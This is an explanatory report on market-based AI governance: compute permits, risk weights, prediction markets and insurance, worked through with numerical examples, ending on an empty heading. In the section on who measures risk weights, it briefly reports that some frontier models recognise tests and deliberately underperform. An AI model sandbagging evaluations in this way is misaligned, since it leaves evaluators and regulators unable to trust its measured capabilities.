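# Market-based approaches to AI governance: prediction markets, auctions and tradeable rights as regulatory tools

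## What does it mean to govern AI through markets?

Under market-based regulation, a government changes what an activity costs, or creates something that firms can buy and sell, and lets the firms decide how to respond. Direct regulation, the usual alternative, prescribes the equipment a firm must fit, the tests it must run or the amount it may emit. Most experience with market-based regulation comes from environmental policy. Many governments tax pollution, and since 2005 the European Union has made power stations and factories hold a tradeable permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers now propose similar schemes for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Some proposals would ration compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems. Others would set up betting markets on AI accidents, let private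 regulators compete for clients, or rely on insurers to price the danger. Nobody has yet tried most of these schemes on AI.

### Why economists call AI risk an externality

An externality is a cost that one party's activity imposes on others without that party paying for it. Factory smoke is the textbook example. Faivre and Cen (2026) apply the concept to individual AI harms in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. When a company releases a model that makes cyberattacks easier, the company and its customers benefit, while the victims bear most of the cost of the attacks. Faivre and Cen also classify catastrophic risks as externalities, such as losing control over AI systems or their use to build biological weapons. The developer keeps the profit from developing more capable AI, while everyone else, including people not yet born, shares the risk.

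Suppose that releasing a model is worth $2 billion to its developer and carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the release is a net loss for society, leaving aside what users gain. But the developer cannot lose more than it owns. If it has $100 billion in assets, its expected loss is only $1 billion, and the release is profitable. Limited liability makes this worse, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* objects that this privilege assumes a firm's harms to others can be insured, regulated or compensated.

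Even the $1 billion assumes that a court would hold the developer liable. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that senior figures in and around the Trump administration prefer existing liability law to new AI rules. But few precedents settle whether the company that built an AI agent or the business that used it must pay for the damage it causes.

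Markets reward some safety work without state intervention. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Accidents such as toxic output or bad legal advice cost those firms money, and competition pushes them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. But the provider may spend too little, because the access fees it can negotiate do not capture the full benefit of its safety work. The model covers lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophes, so the finding that competition increases safety spending concerns harms that already cost some firm money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) identifies a similar problem in safety research, where high upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others give each developer a reason to leave the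 work to its rivals.

Unlike factory smoke, an AI catastrophe would also harm the developer responsible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its model of the race to advanced AI on this shared risk, assuming that a catastrophe would hit every competitor alike. The risk to the developer reduces the externality but does not remove it, because the company still has no commercial reason to account for the harm to everyone else.

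### Charging for harm, and trading the right to cause it

In 1920 the English economist Arthur Pigou set out the case for taxing activities that harm outsiders. If each unit of an activity does $10 of harm, then under a tax of $10 a unit a firm will continue only where a unit is worth more than $10 to it. The government does not need to know which firms can cut back cheaply, because each firm works that out for itself, but it does need to know the size of the harm. Faivre and Cen count this requirement among the main objections to corrective taxes, and for catastrophic AI risk they call the probability and the expected harm inherently speculative. The government also needs something to tax, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists a data centre's electricity, the carbon emissions from AI, and the number of operations a company's computers perform. These can be measured, but none of them measures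 danger. A tax on electricity charges a harmless image generator and a model that can plan cyberattacks the same amount per kilowatt-hour.

Tradeable rights come from a different line of thought. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if two neighbours can bargain cheaply, and the law is clear about who holds the right, they will reach an efficient settlement whoever holds it at the start. Coase knew that bargaining is often expensive, and the billions of people whom an AI catastrophe would affect cannot negotiate with a developer. In 1968 the Canadian economist John Dales proposed a way round this problem for pollution, now called cap-and-trade: the government fixes the total, divides it into transferable rights and lets the holders trade. If two factories each emit 100 tonnes and receive permits for 50, each must cut 50 tonnes unless they can trade. If the first can cut emissions for $10 a tonne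 and the second for $50, those cuts cost $3,000 together. With trade, the first factory cuts all of its 100 tonnes and sells its permits to the second, and the same reduction costs $1,000. A government that issues permits sets the quantity of emissions but not their price, while the reverse is true of a charge on emissions.

### Four jobs for a market

The proposals for AI go well beyond these two remedies, and they want quite different things from a market.

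| Job | Tools | Who buys | Who sells | What the price should reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationing an activity | Permits, auctions | Developers | A regulator at first, then developers with permits to spare | What one more unit of the activity is worth to developers |
| Estimating a risk | Prediction markets, conditional markets | Traders who think an event likelier than the price implies | Traders who think it less likely | The probability of the event |
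| Supplying oversight | Competing private regulators | Developers, under a legal duty | Private firms with a government licence | What it costs to secure the outcomes that the government demands |
| Carrying losses | Insurance, catastrophe bonds | Developers, and insurers that want to pass risk on | Insurers and investors | The expected loss, plus a margin for uncertainty |

The price of a permit does not show how dangerous AI training is. It rises when developers expect more profit from training, whether or not training has become riskier, so any protection has to come from the size of the cap. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes one permit scheme, the "Plan A" of Larsen and colleagues. Countries would cap their total production of robots and compute, sell permits to the highest bidder, let buyers resell them freely, and pay the revenue out to citizens.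 Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, would add a risk weight, a multiplier that requires more permits per unit for riskier activities. Independent evaluators would assess the risk, and permit trading would not change the weight.

Trading compute does not by itself regulate AI. Exchanges have announced or filed for compute futures, contracts whose value follows the price of computing power. These contracts may help a firm plan its costs, but they do not limit anyone's use of chips. Cahill's *The Basis of Intelligence* (2026) found that by 31 August 2026 no such contract had received final approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator, or begun trading on an American exchange.

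Prediction markets produce estimates and do not restrict anyone, so they make no one safer until an official acts on those estimates. For example, a contract might pay $1 if an AI system causes more than $1 billion of damage before the end of next year. If it trades at 4 cents, the implied chance is roughly 4%. A conditional market cancels all trades unless a stated decision is made, so a regulator could compare the contract's price in a market conditional on releasing a model with its price in one conditional on delaying it.

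Prices are harder to interpret when developers must buy oversight. A private regulator may be cheap because it is efficient or because it is lax, and a developer could be content with either. Private regulators are attractive because they have expertise that a government lacks. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that so few firms build frontier systems that the state can keep track of them without massively expanding its capacity.

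In the market for losses, the premium gives developers an incentive to take precautions, because those that do should pay less. An investor who buys a catastrophe bond is selling protection, since the investor earns higher interest in return for losing the money if a defined disaster occurs.

### The general case for market governance

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes four ways that existing commercial practices could give companies a financial reason to make AI safer. Insurers can charge careless firms more. Auditors can check a company's claims about its systems, which gives outsiders grounds to trust those claims. Large customers can set procurement standards, as the US military does with a budget of $916 billion a year. Investors can carry out due diligence on a company's risks before they commit capital. The list is not exhaustive, and the paper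 treats competing private regulators as one structure within which these practices could operate.

Their account of why a business would respond rests on a formula for the risk-adjusted value of an AI investment:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

Here E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of the return (how widely the outcomes vary), and λ measures how much the investor dislikes that variation. With an expected return of $10 million, a standard deviation of $8 million and a λ of 0.5, the investment is worth $6 million. If better testing halves the standard deviation, the investment is worth $8 million, so the investor should pay up to $2 million for the testing.

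Secrecy distorts the calculation. Tomei and colleagues write λ as λ₀ · e^(s·I), where λ₀ is the investor's aversion to risk under full transparency, I is the gap between what AI companies know and what the market knows, and s is the investor's sensitivity to that gap. A positive s makes uninformed investors too timid, and a negative s makes them too bold, as in a burst of AI hype. Tomei and colleagues do not estimate s, so the equation cannot predict which error will occur. It does explain why their main request is for standard disclosures that insurers, buyers and investors could compare, such as a quarterly statement of how much compute a company uses for each stage of training, for safety work and for running its models. They would ask less of start-ups, because compliance costs can wipe out a start-up's operating margin.

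The weak point is E(X), the expected return, because it counts private returns and, as Tomei and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out externalities unless someone adds them. A chatbot that insults customers lowers its owner's expected return, but a model that helps a stranger build a weapon may not, unless a court makes the company pay. In their case studies, too, the losses fell, or threatened to fall, on the companies themselves. Owners of commercial property put on new roofs when their premiums rose, and Zoom brought in outside security firms when its flaws threatened its reputation. Investors pressed BP for fuller disclosure after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 took $105 billion off its market value, but by then some 4.9 million barrels of oil had gone into the sea. None of the cases tests the channels on a frontier developer. Tomei and colleagues concede that market forces alone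 cannot be relied on to protect the public, and they want these channels to work alongside regulation.

### What the state still has to do

Each of these markets needs a public authority to define the right, measure the activity and enforce the rule. Under a permit system, a regulator must decide which training runs count, measure them and punish developers that use more than their permits allow. Christoph, who favours permits, warns that developers may split a large training run into pieces that each fall below the threshold. Private regulators need a government that sets their targets and can withdraw their licences. A prediction market needs a trusted ruling on whether the event happened and a legal right to operate.

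Even insurance, which looks like the most private of the tools, depends on liability law, because a company has little reason to insure against a loss that no court will make it bear. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that AI systems above a certain level of autonomy should carry compulsory financial guarantees, such as liability insurance. Regulators would first have to enforce standard incident reports, auditable records of an AI system's actions, and disclosure formats that make the risk from opaque behaviour measurable. The paper warns that even then, private capital may be unable to insure the system-wide effects of AI that approaches human-level generality.

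Some proponents of market mechanisms do not rely on them for the worst harms. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a scheme in which the people affected by AI agents would help decide how those agents operate, but it excludes catastrophic or irreversible harm, where it holds that an externally set safety ceiling must take priority. The reason, as argued in Common Dreams, is that insurance, bonds and damages work only if someone can pay for the harm afterwards. This objection only partly applies to a cap on permits, because a cap limits the activity beforehand. But the cap is a political decision, and trading only determines who uses the permits.

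### What is law and what is on paper

By December 2026, legislators had gone furthest with oversight. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two September 2026 laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which create state-credentialed private verifiers and a compulsory register of auditors but do not require developers to buy audits. Other statutes create paying customers by making audits mandatory. California's SB 1119 requires independent child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Illinois requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's survey of American frontier-AI rules, *United States*. At the federal level, a bill proposed by the developer Anthropic would require regular reviews by evaluators registered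 with the Department of Commerce. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early draft and one of several competing proposals.

The law also requires some of the disclosure that markets need. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how California, New York and Illinois have built their frontier-AI statutes around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union's AI Act sets transparency and safety requirements for general-purpose models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it was too early to assess in detail whether such requirements change risk.

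Companies can buy AI insurance, but none of the state duties that Tam lists requires them to. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that one policy from the reinsurer Munich Re has a limit of $50 million, while specialist insurers put the biggest AI companies' potential liabilities in the tens of billions of dollars or more. Charges are still rare. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, which targets strain on the grid rather than dangerous models.

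Tradeable compute permits, auctions of the right to train or release a model, and conditional markets to guide AI policy are all still proposals. So are catastrophe bonds for AI, although Tomei and colleagues think a large enough accident might lead to their creation. People already trade on questions about AI in prediction markets, but no known AI statute makes those prices a factor in a regulator's decisions.

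## How would tradeable permits for AI compute work?

A compute permit scheme would follow the same steps as a carbon market. A regulator chooses a unit of compute, decides how many units firms may use over a year, and issues that many permits. Firms then trade the permits with each other. The regulator checks how much compute each firm used and penalises any that used more than their permits allow. Three designs from 2026, each set out in some detail, differ in their aims and in what they limit. One covers the training of powerful models, another covers running models for customers, and the third covers the production of chips and robots.

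### The steps, from unit to penalty

The unit that permits are counted in determines what firms try to save. A regulator could count the operations in a training run, the hours for which a firm runs its chips, the number of chips it owns or the electricity they draw. The EU's AI Act already uses operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it puts extra duties on the developer. Cloud providers log their customers' use by the hour for each graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI work. Because of these records, Christoph considers compute easier to regulate than a model's capabilities. But a developer with its own data centres has no cloud provider to log its use, so the regulator would have to trust the developer's logs or inspect the site.

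The cap has to be lower than what firms would otherwise use, or nobody needs to buy a permit. In the early years of the EU's carbon market, Christoph recounts, regulators issued too many permits and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and emissions under the scheme have fallen by about 47%, although subsidies for wind and solar power also contributed. Setting a cap on compute is harder because demand grows so fast. *AI Cap-and-Trade* cites an estimate that the energy used to train frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2020. If use would otherwise grow at this rate, a cap at double last year's level would cut it by a sixth, and a cap at triple last year's level would have no effect.

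The regulator can sell the permits or give them away. Many of the largest carbon markets give permits away, because firms that had to pay might move to countries with laxer rules. If the permits are free, the regulator needs a formula for allocating them. Under grandfathering, a firm receives a fixed fraction of what it used in some earlier period, so a lab that used 200 units of compute might get permits for 160. This favours whoever used the most compute before the scheme began, and a new lab gets nothing. Under benchmarking, a firm's allocation depends on how much it produces and on how much an efficient firm would pollute, or how much energy it would use, to produce the same amount.

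Trading requires little from the regulator beyond a register of who holds which permits. Deciding whether firms may save permits for later years, as they can in many carbon markets, is harder. A tonne of carbon dioxide does roughly the same damage whether a factory emits it this year or next, but a lab that receives 50 permits a year and saves them for three years could use 200 on a single training run in the fourth.

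The expected penalty for cheating has to exceed the price of a permit. If a permit costs $30 and inspectors catch one unpermitted unit in ten, the fine must exceed $300 a unit, because a firm that cheats expects to pay only a tenth of it. In the EU's carbon market, a firm pays €100, adjusted for inflation, for each tonne it fails to cover, and it must still hand in the missing permits later. Handing in permits late works badly for training runs, because a factory can make up for an extra tonne by emitting one tonne less next year, but a lab that has overrun its permits already has the model. A compute regulator would do better to demand the permits before a run starts.

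### What labs gain from trading

Suppose that one more unit of compute is worth 100 − q dollars to lab A, where q is the number of units it already uses, and 60 − q dollars to lab B. If compute cost nothing and nobody restricted it, A would use 100 units and B would use 60. A regulator now caps the total at 100 and gives each lab 50 permits. The last unit that A uses is then worth $50 to it, while B's last unit is worth only $10. Any price in between makes a sale worthwhile for both labs, and they can gain from further sales until one more unit is worth the same to each:

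100 − q_A = 60 − q_B, with q_A + q_B = 100

The solution is 70 units for A and 30 for B, so A buys 20 permits. If both labs take the market price as given, that price is $30. The 20 extra units are worth $800 to A, since their value falls from $50 for the first to $30 for the last, an average of $40. B gives up units that it values at between $10 and $30 each, or $400 in total. Joint value therefore rises by $400. A pays B $600 for the permits, which leaves each lab $200 better off.

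The initial split affects only who pays whom. If the regulator had given all 100 permits to A, A would have sold 30 to B, and the labs would again have used 70 and 30 units. A would have been $1,500 richer than under the equal split. The cap determines the price, which in this example is (160 − cap) / 2. Cutting the cap to 80 raises the price to $40, and a cap of 160 or more makes permits worthless.

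The $400 goes to the labs, while the public gets the same cap of 100 units with or without trading. Trading also raises A's use from 50 units to 70, which could increase the danger if danger depends more on the largest training run than on total compute.

The example also assumes that B does not mind helping A, although the two may be fierce competitors. Suppose B expects to lose $25 of future business for every permit that A gains. B will then sell only while a permit is worth at least $25 more to A than to B, so trading stops after 7.5 permits instead of 20. The EU's carbon market has less of this problem because it covers thousands of plants, few of which could hurt a competitor by refusing to sell it a permit. With only a handful of frontier developers, there might be very little trade in a compute market.

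### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph's design, published through the World Economic Forum in February 2026, applies to training. A regulator would first decide which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and signs of what the model might be able to do. It would then cap the total compute for these runs over a given period and issue permits in units of compute. Other runs would need no permits.

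The risk weight, the multiplier that makes a riskier run need more permits, gives developers a financial reason to invest in safety. Christoph proposes no figures, but suppose a run takes 1,000 units of compute and permits cost $100,000 each. With a weight of 1.5 the developer needs 1,500 permits, and with a weight of 0.8 it needs 800. Safeguards that lower the weight from 1.5 to 0.8 would save the developer $70 million, so it should be willing to spend up to that amount on them. Without the weight, it would have no such reason to invest, because careless and careful labs would pay the same for each unit of compute.

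Because of the weights, a cap on permits does not fix the total amount of compute. If the regulator issues 12,000 permits and the average weight is 1.5, developers can use 8,000 units of compute. If their safeguards improve until the average weight is 0.8, the same permits cover 15,000 units. The increase may be acceptable because the developers would have better safeguards, but this depends on evaluators judging those safeguards correctly. If they were wrong, developers could use almost twice as much compute without being as safe as their weights implied. The regulator could instead hold actual compute steady by issuing fewer permits as the average weight fell. Developers as a group would then gain no extra compute from better safeguards, although each would still benefit from being safer than its rivals.

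Timing is also a problem, because a developer needs its permits before or during training, when evaluators cannot yet test the finished model. Evaluators could base a provisional weight on the developer's security and earlier models, then revise it once the model is finished and require more permits if the model is more dangerous than expected. Christoph's article does not specify when evaluators would set the weight, and a working scheme would have to settle this.

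Christoph compares the weights to capital rules for banks, which require a bank to hold more capital against a risky loan than against a safe one. A bank that can make a risky loan look safe needs less capital, and some banks have used their own risk models to lower their requirements. An AI developer would have a similar incentive to train its model to do well on the evaluators' tests.

For enforcement, Christoph would use random audits and escalating penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion without watching every run as it happens. Countries could also recognise each other's audits so that developers don't have to repeat the same inspection. Random audits make sense for a tax authority with millions of taxpayers, but if there are only a few dozen high-stakes runs a year, a regulator could probably check every declared run. Finding undeclared runs would be harder and requires broader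 monitoring, which Christoph acknowledges could turn into government surveillance of private innovation.

### Free allowances for running models

*AI Cap-and-Trade*, a January 2026 paper by Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi, proposes a scheme to save energy and help smaller companies compete. It does not try to restrict dangerous models. The scheme covers only inference, the running of a finished model to answer users, and leaves out training because Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on all AI computation would be unrealistic and would damage research. They estimate that inference for OpenAI's 2.5 billion prompts a day requires around 10^27 operations a year, about as many as training a state-of-the-art model.

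Every company whose use exceeds a threshold would receive free allowances, according to a benchmarking formula:

A = O × B × C

Here A is the company's allocation, O is its output in operations, and B is the benchmark, the power that the regulator thinks an operation should need. C is an "assistance factor", normally 1, which the regulator can raise for a company that runs on clean energy or lower for one that has broken the rules.

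Suppose two companies each perform 1,000 million operations and the benchmark is 2 units of energy per million. Each company receives 2,000 allowances. One needs 1.5 units per million operations, so it uses 1,500 allowances and can sell 500. The other needs 2.5 units per million and has to buy 500.

Bornstein and Bedi support the scheme with a small mathematical model. A company chooses a number of operations, x. More operations improve its AI system, whose error is 1/x^k, where k determines how quickly the error falls. Each operation costs a, so the company maximises

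u(x) = −x^(−k) − a·x

Without permits, the company's best choice of compute use is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)), where a is the cost of each operation. Under the permit scheme, each operation also uses an allowance that the company either has to buy at price b or could have sold at that price. This raises the full cost of an operation to a + b and lowers the best choice to x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, use falls from 10 to 5.

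This proof takes the price b as given, but in a real market the price would depend on how many allowances the regulator issued. Suppose all companies are identical and each receives enough allowances for 8 operations. At a price of 0.03, every company would want to perform 5 operations and sell the allowances for the other 3, so there would be no buyers. The price would fall to about 0.0056, where each company would choose to perform 8 operations. If each company received enough allowances for 10, the price would be zero and the scheme would change nothing. The theorem therefore shows that companies use less compute when allowances are expensive, just as they would if they paid a tax of b, but it does not show that allowances would have a positive price.

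The same gap affects Bornstein and Bedi's finding that the scheme can leave a company better off. With the numbers above, a company gains if its free allowances cover more than about 6.7 operations, but only because it sells the surplus. In a market of identical companies, the price reaches 0.03 when each receives enough for 5 operations. No company then has a surplus to sell, and each company's score falls from −0.20 to −0.25. Real companies differ, so some could profit. But allowance sales only move money between companies, so in this model the industry as a whole cannot do better under a cap than without one. The case for the scheme has to rest on benefits outside the model, such as lower emissions.

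The formula also does not fix the total number of allowances. A company that performs more operations has a higher O and receives more allowances. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall each year as companies become more efficient, and they conclude that total operations will fall with it. But if the benchmark falls by 10% while output grows by 50%, the number of allowances rises by 35%. Their own evidence suggests that this could happen. Google has cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold, yet emissions from AI are still rising because people use it more. Bornstein and Bedi define cap-and-trade as a system in which the government fixes the total and nobody can create new allowances. Their formula has more in common with the credit programmes they contrast with cap-and-trade, where companies earn credits for beating a baseline and total emissions can keep growing.

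An allocation that grows with output also weakens the theorem, which treats a company's allowances as fixed. If each operation earns the company enough new allowances for θ operations, the net cost of an operation is a + (1 − θ)·b. For a company at the benchmark, θ is 1, so the permit price cancels out and use returns to 10, its level with no scheme. For a more efficient company, with θ at 1.2, use rises to about 15.8. The effect would be weaker if the regulator measured output as an average over past years, as the EU does, because the extra allowances would arrive later. Companies would still have good reason to use less energy per operation, but their total energy use could rise.

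The regulator could fix this by setting the total first and scaling down every allocation to fit. If the formula produced 135 allowances and the cap was 100, each company would receive about 74% of what the formula gave it. The EU's carbon market has a correction factor that works this way. Companies would still have a reason to run more compute to claim a larger share, but the total would not change.

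Allowances go only to companies above the threshold, so a university laboratory or start-up below it would have none to sell. It would avoid the burden of the scheme, but it would not receive the new income that Bornstein and Bedi hope to give small organisations. A threshold low enough to include such organisations would also subject them to the paperwork.

### Selling permits for chips and robots

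"Plan A" by Larsen and colleagues, published in July 2026 as AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, uses permits in a very different world. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way. They delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Meanwhile, AI systems and robots take over much of industry, and the economy grows faster than any country's ever has.

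The permits are supposed to slow this industrial growth. Participating countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, which they monitor much as they monitor data centres. They also limit the growth of their total production of robots and compute to fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. Firms want more of both than the caps allow, so permits become a major expense, at around $200,000 per robot.

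The AI Futures Project describes the implementation of its plan as a recommendation and the plan's effects as predictions. Larsen and colleagues therefore want governments to adopt the cap, while the $200,000 is their forecast of what firms would pay under it. That forecast depends on how useful robots will be in 2032 and how cheaply factories will be able to make them, and both are very uncertain.

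Production could quadruple every year under the limit, growing sixteenfold in two years and sixty-fourfold in three, which would be extraordinarily fast by today's standards. The limit matters in the scenario only because robots and AI could otherwise build more robots and AI even faster. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, give the limit as one doubling a year. The two figures probably measure different things, since the same summary gives GDP growth of about 85% a year by 2032–33, which is close to one doubling.

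The value of the permits would create great pressure to raise or exceed the cap. If all 80 million robots needed permits at $200,000 each, the permits would be worth $16 trillion, about half of what the American economy produced in 2025. Raising the cap by 1% would allow 800,000 more robots, with permits worth $160 billion at the same price. Manufacturers would lobby hard for such an increase, and each country would watch for signs that the others were exceeding their caps.

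Counting chips is simpler than counting operations, because an inspector can check a building for hardware without reading a developer's logs. Ordinary consumers would barely notice the rules. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that Plan A mainly regulates specialised AI chips (such as the H100, which costs about $40,000), which phones and laptops do not contain. Someone could try to evade the rules by linking hundreds of small chips, but delays and limited memory would make them much less useful than their combined speed suggests.

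Under a limit on chips, an owner could still use the same 10,000 chips to serve a chatbot or to train a new frontier model. Plan A relies on public research and separate guardrails to control training. Christoph's permits would apply to the training run itself, which is closer to what worries regulators, but the regulator would have to know what is happening inside the data centre.

Robots are harder to count than chips because they vary so much. A regulator would have to decide whether a driverless lorry or an automated crane needs a permit. If each robot needs one permit regardless of its size, a permit price of $200,000 would encourage manufacturers to build fewer, larger machines. Industrial capacity could then grow faster than the number of robots.

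### Is compute uniform enough to trade?

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whichever factory emits it, so one permit can stand for any tonne. Compute is less uniform, and even a single chip can have several speeds. *AI Cap-and-Trade* rates the H100 chip at 133.8 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but this is the speed of its general-purpose circuits. The chip's tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in modern AI, can reach about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and roughly double that on 8-bit numbers. A regulator that used the lowest figure to convert chips into operations would underestimate an H100's capacity by a factor of seven or more.

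How much one chip outperforms another also depends on the task. Training a large model keeps the arithmetic circuits busy, but generating text often leaves them idle while data arrives from memory. A new chip with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory might train a model nearly twice as fast but generate text hardly any faster. No single exchange rate between the old chip and the new one would be right for both tasks. The connections between chips matter as well, since 10,000 chips in one building can train a model that would be hard to train on the same chips spread over ten cities.

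Every possible unit therefore leaves firms some way to get more out of a permit.

| Unit | How a regulator could check it | How a firm could get more from one permit |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Training logs | Find better algorithms, so that each operation achieves more |
| Chip-hours | Cloud bills and data-centre records | Switch to faster chips |
| Number of standard chips | Sales records and inspections | Keep each chip busy for more of the day |
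| Electricity | Meters | Buy chips that do more work per unit of energy |

Whether these responses are a problem depends on the purpose of the scheme. Bornstein and Bedi want companies to get more operations from each unit of energy, so they would consider the response in the last row a success. Under Christoph's scheme, better algorithms would weaken the cap, because developers could train more capable models with the same permits. The regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to achieve the same restraint.

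Commodity exchanges also need a standard unit of compute. CME Group and Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), two of the largest exchange operators, plan to offer compute futures, which were still awaiting final approval at the end of August 2026. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission held a consultation that month.

A futures contract can work with a fairly rough unit. If its value follows the average hourly rent for one popular chip, a cloud company that owns a different chip can still use it to insure against falling rents, as long as the two rents usually move together. When they diverge, the company makes a small loss or gain, and it can decide for itself whether the protection is worth that risk.

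The same rough unit would cause more trouble in a permit scheme, because firms would exploit the differences between chips. If one permit covered an hour on any chip, every lab would use its permits on the fastest chips it could buy, and total computing power would grow under an unchanged cap. A regulator could borrow an exchange's definition of a standard chip-hour, but it would also need a conversion rate for every other chip and would have to revise the list with each new generation. Each revision would change the value of permits firms already held. If the regulator decided that a new chip counted as three standard chips instead of two, a lab with permits for 3,000 standard chips could run 1,000 of the new ones instead of 1,500.

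## Would a cap on compute also cap the risk?

A regulator that lets firms trade compute permits one for one assumes that a unit of compute causes the same expected harm whoever uses it. That assumption is safe for carbon but doubtful for compute. Even Christoph, who wants a permit market, writes that "compute is not harm".

### When the more dangerous lab buys

In the earlier example, lab A bought 20 of lab B's 50 permits for a joint gain of $400. Now suppose that each unit of compute does $30 of expected harm to the public when A uses it and $5 when B does. Moving 20 units from B to A adds $600 of harm at A and removes $100 at B. Harm rises by $500, so the trade leaves society $100 worse off. The labs still make the trade because neither pays for the harm.

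If A had been the safer lab, the same trade would have reduced harm. But there is some reason to expect the more dangerous lab to bid more. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that many AI capabilities can serve both good and bad ends, and that people rely more heavily on more capable models, so failures do more damage. The abilities that make a model profitable can therefore also make it dangerous. On the other hand, a rich lab can afford better safeguards.

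Risk weights in proportion to harm would stop this trade. Suppose each permit covers $1 of expected harm, so that A needs 30 permits per unit and B needs 5. Each lab again receives enough for 50 units, which means 1,500 permits for A and 250 for B. To run one more unit, A would have to buy the permits for six of B's units. A's next unit is worth $50, while B's six are worth at least $10 each, so A no longer wants to buy. In fact B gains slightly by buying from A, until a permit is worth the same to both:

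(100 − q_A) / 30 = (60 − q_B) / 5, with 30·q_A + 5·q_B = 1,750

A ends up with 49.7 units and B with 51.6. The labs' joint gain from trading is about $1.35, down from $400.

| Rule | A's units | B's units | Value to the labs | Harm to the public | Value minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 100 | 60 | $6,800 | $3,300 | $3,500 |
| Cap of 100 units, no trading | 50 | 50 | $5,500 | $1,750 | $3,750 |
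| Cap of 100 units, with trading | 70 | 30 | $5,900 | $2,250 | $3,650 |
| Permits weighted by harm, with trading | 49.7 | 51.6 | $5,501 | $1,750 | $3,751 |

Christoph argues that imperfect pricing is better than none, and in this example the unweighted market does beat no cap. But the same market does worse than a cap that forbids trading. Trading would help more if the labs were about equally dangerous and differed only in how much they valued compute.

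### Who could measure the weights?

The $30 and $5 are invented, and a real regulator would have to estimate them. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a formula that could serve as a starting point:

ECAR = C × A × R

ECAR, or "effective compute-at-risk", multiplies a model's effective training compute (C) by its autonomy (A) and its reach (R), which is the share of users and other systems it could affect. Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1. A model with 10^26 operations of training compute, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 would score 4 × 10^25. The same model in a sealed test environment would score almost zero. Because a lab can quickly connect a sealed model to other systems, Mehta sets a minimum value of R for the most capable models. Mehta would use the score to decide how strict a lab's safeguards must be for systems it runs internally, and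 does not propose a permit market.

Autonomy and reach are both scored relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry, so a regulator that used them to weight permits would need a fixed scale. Otherwise, if one developer built a system twice as autonomous as any before it, every other model's autonomy score would halve, and the other developers would need half as many permits even though their models were no safer.

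Evaluators also need access to the models. Mehta counts the hours that experts have spent testing a model and gives less weight to hours with limited access. An hour through the public interface, for example, might count for a fifth of an hour with full access to the model's internals. Models with little testing would face stricter safeguards. In a permit scheme, the same rule would give developers a reason to grant evaluators access. But some frontier models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform. Independent researchers also struggle to pay for the computing power that testing requires. At a panel covered in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier warned that only people with access to AI chips can do the research needed to hold labs accountable.

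Developers could gain or lose a lot of money depending on the result. Suppose that after the 1,750 permits are issued, A persuades the evaluators to halve its weight to 15, although its compute is as dangerous as before. A's 1,500 permits now cover 100 units. After trading, A uses 97 units and B uses 59. The true harm rises from $1,750 to $3,205, almost as much as with no cap, and the public bears the whole increase. A gains about $1,250, so it could profitably spend up to that amount on winning the lower weight. B gains about $39 because permits have become cheap, so it has little reason to dispute A's claim unless it fears A as a competitor.

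Bank regulators have faced the same kind of gaming. Mehta describes one response in the international Basel rules, called an "output floor". A bank can use its own models to calculate its risk-weighted assets, but the result can't be less than 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. With the same floor, A's weight could fall from 30 to no lower than 21.75, and harm would rise to about $2,310 instead of $3,205.

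A floor helps only if the standard weight is roughly right, and standard weights would be harder to set for AI than for banks. A bank's accounts have to balance, which gives auditors something to check, but no similar rule applies to a model's capabilities. A bank also has trading partners who constantly reassess how risky it is. Mehta acknowledges the objection that ratios and buffers could give false assurance by making AI regulation look rigorous.

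### Why regulate compute at all?

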